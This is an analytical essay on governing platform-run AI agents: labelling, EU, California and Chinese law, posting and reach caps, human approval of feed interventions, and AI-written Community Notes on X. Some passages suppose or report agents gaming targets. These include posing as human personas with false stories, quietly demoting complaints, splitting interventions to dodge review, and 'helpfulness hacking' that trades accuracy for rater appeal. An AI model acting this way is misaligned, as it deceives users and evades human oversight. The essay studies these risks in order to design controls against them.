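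Warning people about a chatbot doesn't always reduce its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a chatbot that flattered its users, with 2,610 participants. The basic AI label made no detectable difference. Labels that warned of the flattery or its effects slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but they had little effect on whether its advice swayed people and didn't make them feel less understood or cared for.

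The difference may be because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card named the exact opinion the chatbot would push, so participants knew what to resist. A warning about flattery describes only a general habit, so someone can accept that a chatbot tends to flatter and still believe what it says about them.

A label such as "run by GardenNet to increase replies" is somewhere between the two. It discloses a specific target, but the target isn't an opinion that readers can guard against. Readers could learn from the label why the agent asks so many questions, but not whether a particular answer is slanted. None of these experiments disclosed an engagement target, but a platform could easily test such a label by showing it to half of its users.

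The company would also be describing its own motives. It could write "here to help you find answers", which may be true but omits the target. For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making disclosures of purpose binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the label with the measure the company uses to choose between versions of the agent.

### Unlabelled accounts next to labelled ones

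Labelling some bots can make unlabelled ones more convincing. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a study in which labels made AI-generated content seem less authentic and nearby unlabelled content seem more authentic. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar effect for warnings, and the effect persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

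If a platform labelled everyone else's bots but not its own agent, the agent would pass for human more easily than it did before the labelling scheme existed. Huffman told Reddit's users, "If you see that label, you know you're interacting with a machine". Users may reasonably conclude that an account without the label belongs to a person.

A platform could weaken this inference by also labelling human activity, so that users treat an unmarked account as unknown. Instagram is starting to mark posts "captured with a camera" when they come from the camera in its app. Reddit plans to ask some suspicious accounts to confirm that a person is behind them, for instance with a passkey, which requires a physical action on a device. PPC Land notes that a passkey can't show whether several accounts belong to different people.

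Labelling an agent may also reduce trust in it more when its posts appear alongside human ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which participants read Airbnb profiles written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Social media feeds also mix human and AI content, whereas users in a private chat with an assistant know that every answer comes from AI. However, the Airbnb result is based on the trust participants reported, and they may behave differently.

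### European law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. This isn't required when it would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant, and circumspect", in the wording quoted by Olejnik. The Act doesn't prescribe an interface, though the European Commission has published a badge that companies can use.

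The duty contains no general exemption for a platform's own agent. A social media company that secretly ran an agent posing as a gardener to chat with other gardeners would probably breach it. An account named "Meta AI" is more likely to fall under the exception, since most people would recognise it as software. But the exception depends on whether users can tell they're dealing with AI, so it wouldn't make a false story about having a child acceptable.

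The experiments give some idea of when AI is obvious. Almost everyone who used Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chat window recognised the chatbot without a label, but only 31% of the people who read Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled text thought AI had written it. A company could therefore argue that its assistant doesn't need a label in a private chat, but would struggle to argue the same about comments in a thread. These averages don't settle the legal question, because the test refers to a reasonably observant person, not a typical one.

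It is less clear whether an agent "interacts directly" with someone who scrolls past its post. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but readers can't see a mark that only software can detect unless the platform displays it.

The title of Olejnik's post responding to Meta's plans for AI accounts calls indistinguishable bots illegal. His explanation supports the narrower conclusion that Meta would have to mark them clearly as artificial, which Liv's label arguably did.

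The first paragraph of Article 50 also doesn't require the company to disclose the agent's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to name the sponsor and, when they use personal data to target people, to explain the main criteria. That regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but a similar rule for platform agents might require a company to state that it measures an agent by replies or time spent.

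### California and China

California's narrower bot law, SB 1001, as enacted in 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. The law fits a company that sells subscriptions through fake messages, as the FTC accused NGL of doing. It poorly fits an agent with a reply target, because a member who replies to an agent posing as a gardener has neither bought anything nor voted. The replies may increase the platform's advertising revenue, but a prosecutor would have to show that the deception was meant to bring about a sale.

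China's rules are broader. Gao and colleagues describe its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content as the only nationwide rules that require labels on every kind of AI-generated content in any public online space. China has had separate rules for AI services that imitate human interaction since July 2026.

As Gao and colleagues describe them, the labelling measures would cover a platform agent's posts whether or not the agent was trying to sell anything. They would also seem to cover comments that an agent drafted and a real user posted, which Reddit's [App] label leaves unmarked. To label those comments, a platform would have to track which ones began as its agent's suggestions. It could do so easily because its own software supplied the words.

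## What do limits on posting achieve?

Even if Rosie is labeled as software, it can still write half the comments that members of a gardening group read. A rate limit caps how many actions of one kind an agent may take in a given time. An agent limited to ten posts a day can still post ten false stories, but the limit restricts its share of the conversation and gives people time to notice mistakes.

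Suppose that at 9 a.m. the agent starts recommending ten times the safe dose of a copper spray, and a moderator notices at 1 p.m. At one post a second, the agent could have repeated the advice 14,400 times by then. A limit of two posts an hour would have kept that to about eight, and the moderator could correct every post by hand.

In *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues followed MoltBook, a discussion site for AI agents, for 40 days. Among the 100 most active agents still running at the end, about 26% of the gaps between consecutive actions lasted less than a second.

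A rate limit can also make deception more attractive. In the earlier invented example, a question from the agent's labelled account added 0.8 replies and a comment under a human persona added 2.0. Without a cap, an agent that needs 40 replies a day can get them with 50 honest questions. With a cap of 20 posts a day, honest questions bring in only 16 replies, while persona comments bring in 40. A company that caps posts should therefore also bar human personas.

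### How a token bucket works

Engineers often enforce rate limits with a method called a token bucket. The permission check keeps a count of tokens for the agent, and each post uses one. New tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the check blocks any new post or holds it until another token arrives.

Suppose a bucket holds five tokens, gains one every 30 minutes, and is full at 9:00:

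| Time | What happens | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent posts five times | 0 |
| 9:10 | The agent tries to post again, and the check refuses | 0 |
| 9:30 | A token arrives, and the agent posts once | 0 |
| 11:00 | Three more tokens have arrived, and the agent posts once | 2 |
| 12:30 | Three more tokens have arrived, and the bucket is full | 5 |

If a full bucket holds B tokens and gains r tokens an hour, the most the agent can post in the next t hours is

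B + rt.

With a bucket of 5 tokens and a refill of 2 per hour, an agent can make up to 5 + 2 × 24 = 53 posts in a day. In the copper spray example, it can make up to 5 + 2 × 4 = 13 posts in the four hours before the moderator steps in, because it can use its saved tokens at the start. A smaller bucket reduces such bursts, and a slower refill reduces the total over a day or a week.

A daily counter that resets at midnight controls bursts of posts less well. If the limit is 53, an agent can post 53 times at 23:59 and another 53 at 00:01.

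### What the cap counts

The company also has to decide what each bucket covers. A cap that looks strict by one count can be loose by another, as these invented limits show:

| Cap | Example | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Per agent | 50 posts a day | Put all 50 in one thread, or run as 1,000 copies |
| Per thread | 2 comments | Comment twice in every thread on the site |
| Per recipient | 1 uninvited message a week | Message a million people once each |
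| Across all copies | 10,000 posts a day in total | Aim most of them at a few groups |

The company can combine these caps by requiring a token from every bucket that applies. A comment might need one from the agent's bucket, one from the thread's and one from the bucket that all copies share. If any of these buckets is empty, the system blocks the comment.

The shared limit matters because a company can start another copy of an agent in seconds, and each copy would otherwise bring its own allowance. The limit should apply to the operator rather than the account name, so that the company can't get a new allowance by giving the next copy a different name.

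Fixed numbers also work badly across groups of different sizes. Ten posts a day make up 1% of a group whose members write 990, but half of a group whose members write ten. A company that cares about the agent's share can cap that directly. If members write h comments and the agent's share must not exceed s, the agent may write at most

a = s × h / (1 − s)

comments. For a share of 10%, this allows one agent comment for every nine from members. The count of members' comments has to exclude any that the agent drafted for them, because otherwise it could increase its own allowance by suggesting more.

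### Answering only when summoned

A trigger limit allows an agent to post only after a user takes some action. In the most common form, the agent may only reply when a user summons it, so it stays silent in threads where nobody does.

On 23 February 2026, X limited replies by software from many outside developers. The software can reply to a post through X's programming interface only if the post's author has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts, according to X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its developer changelog. X described the change as a response to spam from language models. It also restricted how software can mention or quote users, which should make it harder for two bots to keep prompting each other to reply.

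X's written guidelines already prohibited uninvited replies, and its servers now reject them. OpenTweet (2026), which sells a posting tool, was still explaining these failed replies to its customers in August.

The rule has large exceptions. Cubbins, who covers online platforms for PiunikaWeb, reports that it applies to the Free, Basic, Pro and Pay-Per-Use plans but exempts Enterprise customers and a category called Public Utility apps. Automated accounts can also still publish original posts. People who receive uninvited replies have no say in whether the sender has an Enterprise contract, though X might reasonably trust a business under contract more than an anonymous developer.

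In April, X stopped letting software follow, like or quote on any of its self-serve plans. It also set the price of a post with a link at $0.20 and left a summoned reply at $0.01. These prices discourage outsiders from posting links in bulk, but they wouldn't restrain X's own agent, because X would be paying itself.

Automated replies continued after the February rule. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the company had found and removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* quotes him as saying that most of the accounts posted about artificial intelligence to build an audience and attract paid promotion from AI companies.

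The figure comes from X alone, and without a count from before February, it can't show whether the rule reduced the problem. Bier's quoted posts also didn't explain how the accounts got their replies onto the site. The February rule covers the programming interface, but a spammer can also write software that operates the website as a person would. Bier said one spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months as X blocked each one. Some spammers had used Grok, X's own chatbot, for their replies until X blocked that too.

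Stopping these accounts also risks blocking legitimate users. One user told Bier that X had flagged his account as spam and reinstated it about 12 hours after he asked for a review.

A rule that agents may post only when summoned should hold better for a platform's own agent than for outside agents, because the platform can block any post that skips the permission check. The rule would be weaker if it counted tags that the agent had asked for. An agent with a target number of replies could end every answer with "Tag me if you'd like to know more", and each tag would let it post again. A company could forbid such invitations and allow only one reply per tag.

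The effect of a limit also depends on who may summon the agent. According to OpenTweet, X lets a bot reply only to the person who summoned it. Under this rule, a stranger can still bring a bot into someone else's thread, as people can with Meta AI on Threads. A stricter rule would let the person who started the thread decide whether anyone can summon an agent there.

### Chatbots that message first

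Meta has tested a looser rule for when chatbots can send messages in private chats. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for "Project Omni", which trained chatbots to message users without being asked. People design these chatbots in Meta's AI Studio, but the chatbots run on Meta's services. In one sample message, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks.

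Meta tested chatbots that message users first, and Business Insider reported two main limits on them, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*. A chatbot could write first only to someone who had sent at least five messages within 14 days, and it could send only one follow-up if the person didn't answer. A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that the user had to have started the conversation and that the chatbot would not write again if the user ignored its message, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*. Meta also confirmed the test to TechCrunch, whose report appears in BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*.

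The purpose was commercial. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) describes an effort to bring users back and keep them, and the guidelines, as quoted by Engadget, mention "re-engagement and user retention". This aim is close to a behavioural target, although none of these reports gives a number.

Allowing only one follow-up is a sensible cap per recipient. It stops a chatbot from pestering someone who has lost interest, and it lets a user end the contact by doing nothing. It doesn't cap the total number of messages, since ten million eligible users could each receive one. The reports don't make clear whether the limit applied to each user or to each chatbot. If it applied to each chatbot, someone who had chatted enough with six characters could get six messages.

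If Meta scored a chatbot on how many users came back, the five-message threshold could create an incentive to get a fifth message from a user who had sent four, because the chatbot could then write first. Reviewers checked sample messages for relevance and tone, according to The Decoder, but the coverage includes no results from the test. It is unknown whether users welcomed the messages or whether the limits affected their response.

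### Rule changes on MoltBook

MoltBook offers more data on what happens when a site changes its limits. The agents there belong to users, but they regularly fetch a checklist from the site and follow it, so the site can change the behaviour of thousands of agents at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of MoltBook's instruction files to find the dates of six changes in early 2026. They compared activity in the week before and the week after each change, though they had only four days of data after the last one.

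| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes, not every four hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | On their first day, agents may make 3 posts and 20 comments and create 1 community | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.91 to 3.96 |
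| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts fell there from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes public, and looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | A new checklist that discourages needless posting | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

After the first-day cap of 8 February, total activity by new agents fell by 88%. Almost the whole drop was in comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to about 0.4. Posts per new agent fell only from 3.78 to 3.57.

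A cap of 20 comments seems unlikely to explain an average of 0.4 by itself. It could do so only if fewer than one new agent in 50 had been writing 20 or more comments, and those few had written nearly all of new agents' comments. This is possible, since the paper gives only averages. But comments fell across the whole site that week, from a peak of 2.2 million in one day to fewer than 10,000 a day by 11 and 12 February. In the entire week before the cap, new agents wrote only about 710,000 comments on their first days, so most of the comments that disappeared must have come from agents the cap didn't cover.

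The newcomers had changed too. Their number rose from 24,478 in the week before the cap to 68,629 in the week after, and a token-trading craze was under way. Agents that joined to post token commands had little reason to comment. The average of 3.57 posts is also above the supposed limit of three, so either MoltBook didn't enforce the cap strictly or the study measured the first day differently.

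The shorter check-in interval of 5 February is similarly puzzling. It loosened a limit, since agents that check in eight times as often have eight times as many chances to comment. Yet the share of posts that received any comment fell by almost two-thirds. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the number of posts grew faster than the agents' capacity to comment on them. That is plausible, but the week after the change also included the first days of the new-agent cap, the arrival of many newcomers and the flood of token posts, so the data can't show how much each contributed to the fall.

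Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from all six changes that hard constraints work on agents and soft guidance doesn't. Their last case fits that conclusion poorly, because they attribute the 48% fall in posting around 1 March to an instruction in the new checklist, "do NOT post just because it's been a while", rather than to a cap. If they are right about the cause, a well-placed instruction cut posting by nearly half, while the explicit limit of 100 comments a day had no visible effect.

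MoltBook is at best a rough guide to a platform's own agents. Its agents ran on their owners' machines under many different set-ups, and no human members were there to react to them. A social media company could run a much cleaner test by giving its agent different posting caps in randomly chosen groups and comparing how much the members talk to each other.

### Why posts are the wrong thing to count

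A platform decides how many people see each post, so the number of posts says little about an agent's influence. If an agent publishes n posts and each gets v views on average, its total is n × v:

| What the agent publishes | Views per post | Total views |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary posts | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 promoted post | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

A cap on posts limits only how many posts an agent makes, while the company's ranking system determines how many views each one gets. GardenNet, the fictional company from the last section, could cut its agent from 1,000 posts a day to one and announce a 99.9% reduction. If it promoted that post enough to get 50 times as many views as the thousand ordinary ones combined, it would still show the agent to far more people than before.

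An agent can have high standing on a platform while posting very little. On MoltBook, whose ranking also depends on votes, the agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had made only four posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues suspect that the agent didn't earn this karma and that someone assigned it. A platform could also assign karma to its own agent.

To limit influence, the company has to cap reach as well as posts. If it allows at most N posts and V views a day, the agent must satisfy both

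n ≤ N and n × v ≤ V.

If V were 100,000, the ranking system would stop recommending the agent's posts once they reached that many views. An urgent flood warning might deserve more views, and an employee could approve the exception. The cap should also count the extra views that other people's posts get because the agent promoted them. Otherwise, an agent that writes nothing could push an angry post to five million people and still record no posts or views of its own.

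A cap on total reach has the opposite weakness, because it can fail to restrict an agent that posts a little in each of many groups. Suppose GardenNet allows its agent ten posts a day in each group and runs it in 100,000 groups. The agent then publishes a million posts a day. If five members see each one, the total is five million views, the same as for the single promoted post.

The promoted post is one public statement, and anyone who spots an error in it can correct it where its other readers will see. The million posts are spread over 100,000 separate conversations, and the agent writes half the posts in a group whose members write only ten a day. If it slightly favours one brand of fertiliser, each group's moderator sees a handful of harmless recommendations and can't tell that the same advice is appearing in every other group.

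A 10% limit on the agent's share would cut it to one post a day in a group of that size. If all 100,000 groups were that small, the agent's copies could still make 100,000 posts a day in total, so GardenNet would also need the shared cap across all copies. Moderators can check the agent's share in their own groups, but only GardenNet can add up the total. It would have to publish daily counts of its agents' posts and views for anyone else to check that cap.

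## When should a human approve changes to what users see?

With a cap on its agent's posts and their reach, GardenNet could still let the agent reorder everyone else's posts. Suppose the company scores the agent on how calm discussions are, and members are angry about a new subscription fee. The agent could meet its target without posting anything, by moving their complaints far down the feed. The group would look calm, and newcomers would assume that few people mind the fee.

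Demoting the complaints is a visibility intervention, meaning any action that changes who sees a piece of content. Other examples are promoting a post, removing it and attaching a note to it. Visibility interventions need a separate control because rules on accounts, personas, labels and posting apply only to what the agent publishes. In the earlier example, an agent that could no longer use personas met its target by promoting angry posts.

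Users also have more trouble noticing an intervention than a comment. Members can read bad advice that the agent posts and argue with it. But when the agent demotes a member's comment, the author sees only that few people replied, which also happens to dull comments, and other members see no sign of the demotion. Demoting comments can mislead members about how many people hold a view, much as sock puppets can.

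### Approving actions, approving policies and checking afterwards

A company can give a person control over interventions at different points. The strictest option is to have a reviewer approve each action. The permission check holds the agent's request until the reviewer has seen the post, the proposed change and the number of people it would affect. The reviewer should also see whether the change would help the agent reach its target.

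Alternatively, a person can approve a policy in advance and let software apply it. An approver can foresee the effects of a specific policy, such as "Move a question down the feed for 24 hours if the same member asked it in the past week." "Demote low-quality posts" is too vague, because the agent would still make almost every decision. Before approving a policy, the approver can test it on last month's posts to see what it would have moved.

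The company can also let interventions take effect immediately and have people check a sample or answer complaints later. This works when a mistake is easy to repair, such as keeping a recipe thread out of the feed for a day. It doesn't work for a flood warning, which may be useless by the time someone restores it.

### One million decisions a day

A large platform can't have people approve every intervention. Suppose its agent proposes one million a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each:

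1,000,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000,000 seconds ≈ 8,333 hours.

If each reviewer spends six hours a day on decisions, at 30 seconds per decision, the company needs about 1,390 reviewers on duty every day, or about 1,940 on the payroll if they work five days a week. Thirty seconds is enough to read a comment but rarely enough to check a factual claim. At 90 seconds per decision, the company would need about 4,170 reviewers on duty.

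With only 1,000 reviewers, the company could finish 720,000 decisions a day at the original pace, and the queue would grow by 280,000 a day. A manager could prevent this backlog by asking each reviewer for a decision every 21.6 seconds, but each request would get less attention. The company could instead let requests expire. Expired requests should count as refusals, because if the software treats silence as consent, an agent can get more changes approved by submitting more requests.

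### Which interventions deserve a person's time?

Review in advance is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Let p be the chance that an intervention is wrong, V the number of people it affects before someone can reverse it, h the average harm to each of them, d the share of wrong interventions that a reviewer would catch, and c the cost of the review. A person should decide first when

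p × V × h × d > c.

Reach and reversibility both affect V. If 2,000 people an hour would have seen a post, a wrongful demotion affects 2,000 people if it lasts an hour and 48,000 if it lasts a day. Political sensitivity raises h. It also makes small errors add up, because an agent that demotes one party's posts slightly more often than another's pushes opinion in one direction, even if nobody would object to any single decision.

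No company can measure h precisely, but it can sort interventions roughly. GardenNet might use these invented tiers:

| Intervention | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Small reach, easy to reverse | Move a repeated question down one group's feed | A policy approved in advance, with a 1% sample checked afterwards |
| Large reach or hard to reverse | Promote a post to 500,000 people, or delete a thread | One person approves it first |
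| Politically sensitive, or about GardenNet itself | Demote complaints about a councillor or the new fee | Two people approve it first, neither of them responsible for the agent's target |

Suppose 990,000 of the million daily interventions fall in the first row, 9,500 in the second and 500 in the third. Checking the sample at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours. Spending two minutes on each intervention in the second row takes 317 hours. The third row contains the decisions that matter most, and having two reviewers spend ten minutes each on every one takes 167 hours. The total is about 567 hours a day, or 95 reviewers.

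An agent could avoid review by dividing a large intervention into small ones. A thousand demotions that each affect 900 people could together bury a topic. The permission check should add up interventions on the same subject and assign the tier itself. It should also send a decision back to a person if a post that began with 200 readers starts to reach 200,000.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

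Community Notes on X is the best-measured case of people approving an AI system's proposed interventions. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate them. According to X, a note appears publicly only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

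The system doesn't count votes. It uses a bridging rule, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the central formula, which predicts the rating r that user u gives note n:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this user is compared with others. The factors f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the software infers from past ratings. When the viewpoints match, the product of f_u and f_n is positive and the predicted rating rises. The note's helpfulness score, i_n, is the part of its appeal that viewpoint doesn't explain.

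Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, μ is 0.5, and all users are equally generous. Left-leaning users have a factor of −1 and right-leaning users +1.

| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Overall approval | f_n | Score, i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 0 | 0.2 |

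Note A has more support, but its viewpoint explains all of that support, so Note B scores higher. The real system estimates these values from the ratings and also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Meta applies the same principle to notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

The rule makes it harder for one political camp, or an agent that flatters it, to control what appears, but it also leaves many disputes undecided. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found that the features that make Community Notes credible also limit how well it handles high-stakes or polarising content. A platform that used the rule for demotions might welcome this caution, since a post would stay where it was without agreement, but when the rule is used for corrections, disputed false claims go without a note.

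### AI-written notes in front of human raters

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose Community Notes through a programming interface, while people still rate them. In *AI Writers on Community Notes* (June 2026), the R Street Institute, a US think tank, found that 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes in the first seven months. These were 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of those shown to the public.

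X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. AI notes also took less of the raters' time, with 304 ratings for every note shown, compared with 908 for human notes. These figures include ratings of notes that X didn't show.

The two groups wrote about different posts, so these figures do not establish that AI writes better notes. X offers AI writers posts that users have already flagged as misleading, whereas people can write about any post. For a closer comparison, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, they used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

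Here X showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.07%) than of the human notes (18.02%). The human rate was about twice the 8.9% that R Street Institute found across the whole site. AI writers probably receive posts on which any competent note is more likely to be shown, which would explain at least part of the AI notes' advantage in the institute's data.

Li and Bakker's AI usually had to wait for users to flag a post, so they don't conclude that it wrote worse notes. Where a post had both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first, and human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for AI notes. Individual raters preferred the AI notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes, and right-leaning raters about 0.01 higher. When Li and Bakker recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every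 note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. The difference in how many AI and human notes would then have qualified for display was too small to rule out chance.

Both studies found that AI sometimes writes notes where none are needed. On the same posts, an average of 36.6% of the critical ratings of Li and Bakker's AI notes had the tag "not needed", compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI sometimes fact-checked jokes. A reviewer who only asks whether a note is accurate would approve such a correction, so an approval form should also ask whether the intervention is needed.

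### X's own note writer

These figures did not initially show how much of the AI writing came from X itself. Li and Bakker used their own AI writer, and R Street Institute couldn't identify who ran the accounts it studied. In May 2026 the news site Indicator reported that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of that month. It said power over notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

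In September, Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, reported that the largest AI writer is the company's own Community Writer, which uses two versions of Grok. Between 2 and 29 June, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown. Some of the eight accounts that Indicator counted in May therefore probably belonged to X.

This makes the Community Writer a platform-operated agent with a behavioural target, since its designers tuned it to maximise the number of notes that raters find helpful. Raters can see from purple text on the rating form that AI wrote a note. Miller and colleagues mention no label that identifies X as the operator, though the writer's published code lists its accounts. A contributor may therefore know that AI wrote a note without knowing that X operates the AI.

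X says it holds the writer to the same rules as outside writers. To begin publishing, an AI writer must submit 50 notes that pass automated checks for working links, abuse and opinionated language. Its daily allowance then depends on a hit rate, calculated over the past 14 days:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rejected) / all notes.

The calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. If raters approve 15 of 100 notes, reject 5 and leave 80 undecided, the hit rate is 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 20% allows the maximum of 500. Tying volume to approval is clever because an agent that wastes reviewers' time can then submit fewer notes.

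The maximum may not constrain X, though. Miller and colleagues say the writer uses several accounts, and their figures imply that it submitted notes on about 1,430 posts a day. The limit of 500 appears to apply to each account. If so, X can exceed it by adding accounts, and so could any other operator if X admitted enough of its accounts.

Human approval also doesn't cover what the agent decides not to propose. The Community Writer uses one model to predict which posts are likely to earn a helpful note and skips most of the rest. X's largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which people had written a successful note. The model's filtering reduced that share to 55.8%, dropping about a quarter of those posts. People on X can fill such gaps because they can write notes on any post. If an agent were the only one proposing interventions, reviewers would never learn what it had skipped.

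Another model withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, and withdrawn notes still count against the writer's allowance. But a prediction and a few early ratings can remove a note before a wider group has seen it.

### When the system also decides on revisions

On 5 February 2026 X launched Collaborative Notes, in which a contributor asks for a note, Grok drafts it, and others rate the draft and suggest changes. According to X's description, quoted in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, the system reviews this input and "decides whether the new version is a meaningful improvement". The system therefore determines which suggestions reach the text, although people still determine whether a version appears publicly.

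De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined every collaborative note up to 5 May, covering 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. The system used 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement and 4% of those that objected to AI involvement. These low rates are partly reasonable, because a comment like "AI shouldn't write these" gives Grok nothing to edit. But about a fifth of all suggestions concerned whether the post needed a note under the programme's policies, the kind of judgement that AI writers often get wrong.

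The suggestions helped. Both the last and the best versions scored higher than the first drafts, although scores often fell from one version to the next. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone.

A shortage of raters explains some of this gap. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters across all their versions, compared with 12 for notes by AI alone and 23 for notes by people alone. When Grok produced a second version, only 40.9% of those who had rated the first came back. The posts may also have been harder, since 76.5% had attracted no other note.

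De and colleagues suggest carrying some information from earlier ratings over to new versions, using people who rated both versions to estimate how the others would respond. This would reduce the shortage of ratings, but approval would mean less because the system would count people as supporting words they had never read. A platform could accept that for a corrected spelling, but it should ask raters again if the agent has changed a claim or a source.

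### Do approvals mean anything?

People who supervise automated systems often accept the systems' recommendations without checking them properly, a tendency known as automation bias. The risk is higher when a system is usually right. A reviewer who has approved 300 sensible demotions in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad, and checking it carefully takes longer than approving it.

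A high approval rate may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewers are inattentive. If GardenNet's reviewers approve 98% of requests, the company could test them by inserting 100 requests that it knows to be wrong. Reviewers who approve only five of these are doing their job, but those who approve 90 are catching just 10% of the bad requests (d = 0.1 in the earlier inequality) and mostly adding delay.

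The approval rate for Community Notes depends on whether undecided notes are counted. In R Street Institute's data, X showed only 18.0% of AI notes, but most of the rest never received a verdict. Among notes that did, 88.8% of AI notes passed, compared with 68.5% of human notes. The raters didn't approve everything, but these rates don't measure how many of the approved notes were accurate.

In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to check 634 human-written notes on health claims, all of which raters had found helpful. It judged whether each note's sources were relevant and whether the note represented them correctly. About 89% passed the relevance check, and 75% passed both. In one failure, a note disputed a false claim about heart damage from COVID-19 vaccines but linked to a page on heart disease that didn't mention vaccines.

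Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. They may be right, but their evidence shows only that raters missed problems, not that fluent writing was the reason. Another AI model also did most of the judging. A note can be true even if its source doesn't support it. Miller and colleagues cite a different study, which found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Both results can be true if raters are fairly good at recognising true statements but seldom open the links.

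An AI writer could learn to exploit that habit. In a 2025 design paper, Li and colleagues, some of them from X's Community Notes team, warned of "helpfulness hacking", where a model trained on ratings learns to write persuasive notes that aren't accurate. El and Zou found a version of this problem when they trained a model to win likes. X has since trained its Community Writer on what raters found helpful. Miller and colleagues evaluate the writer mainly by raters' verdicts, so their results can't show whether training made its notes more accurate or only more appealing to raters.

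None of these studies measures automation bias directly. That would require showing raters the same note with and without the AI label, or planting false notes, which would be hard to justify on a live site. The studies also cover volunteers who choose what to rate. An employee who has to work through a queue of an agent's requests to meet a quota might be much less careful.

### Too few raters, and the case for automating them

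Community Notes uses far more human time per decision than the 30 seconds in GardenNet's calculation. R Street Institute assumes that a rating takes 1.5 minutes, so the 304 ratings behind each AI note shown take 7.6 hours. At that rate, a million approvals a day would need more than a million people, each rating for six hours a day. X's own writer had notes shown on only about 130 posts a day in June. The method suits a small number of prominent interventions but could not cover every change to a feed.

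Approval is also too slow for posts that spread quickly. For AI notes that received a verdict, the median time to get one was six hours. In Wu and colleagues' larger set of 30,791 health notes, 87.9% never got enough ratings for any verdict.

More AI-written Community Notes put more pressure on the same pool of volunteer raters. An early analysis by the Tow Center, reported in the Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of visible notes each day. By June 2026, X's own AI writer alone was writing more than half. Platforms had already cut back on paid fact-checking. After buying Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking and turned to Community Notes, and Meta has ended third-party fact-checking in the United States. Volunteers took over work that staff and professional fact-checkers had done.

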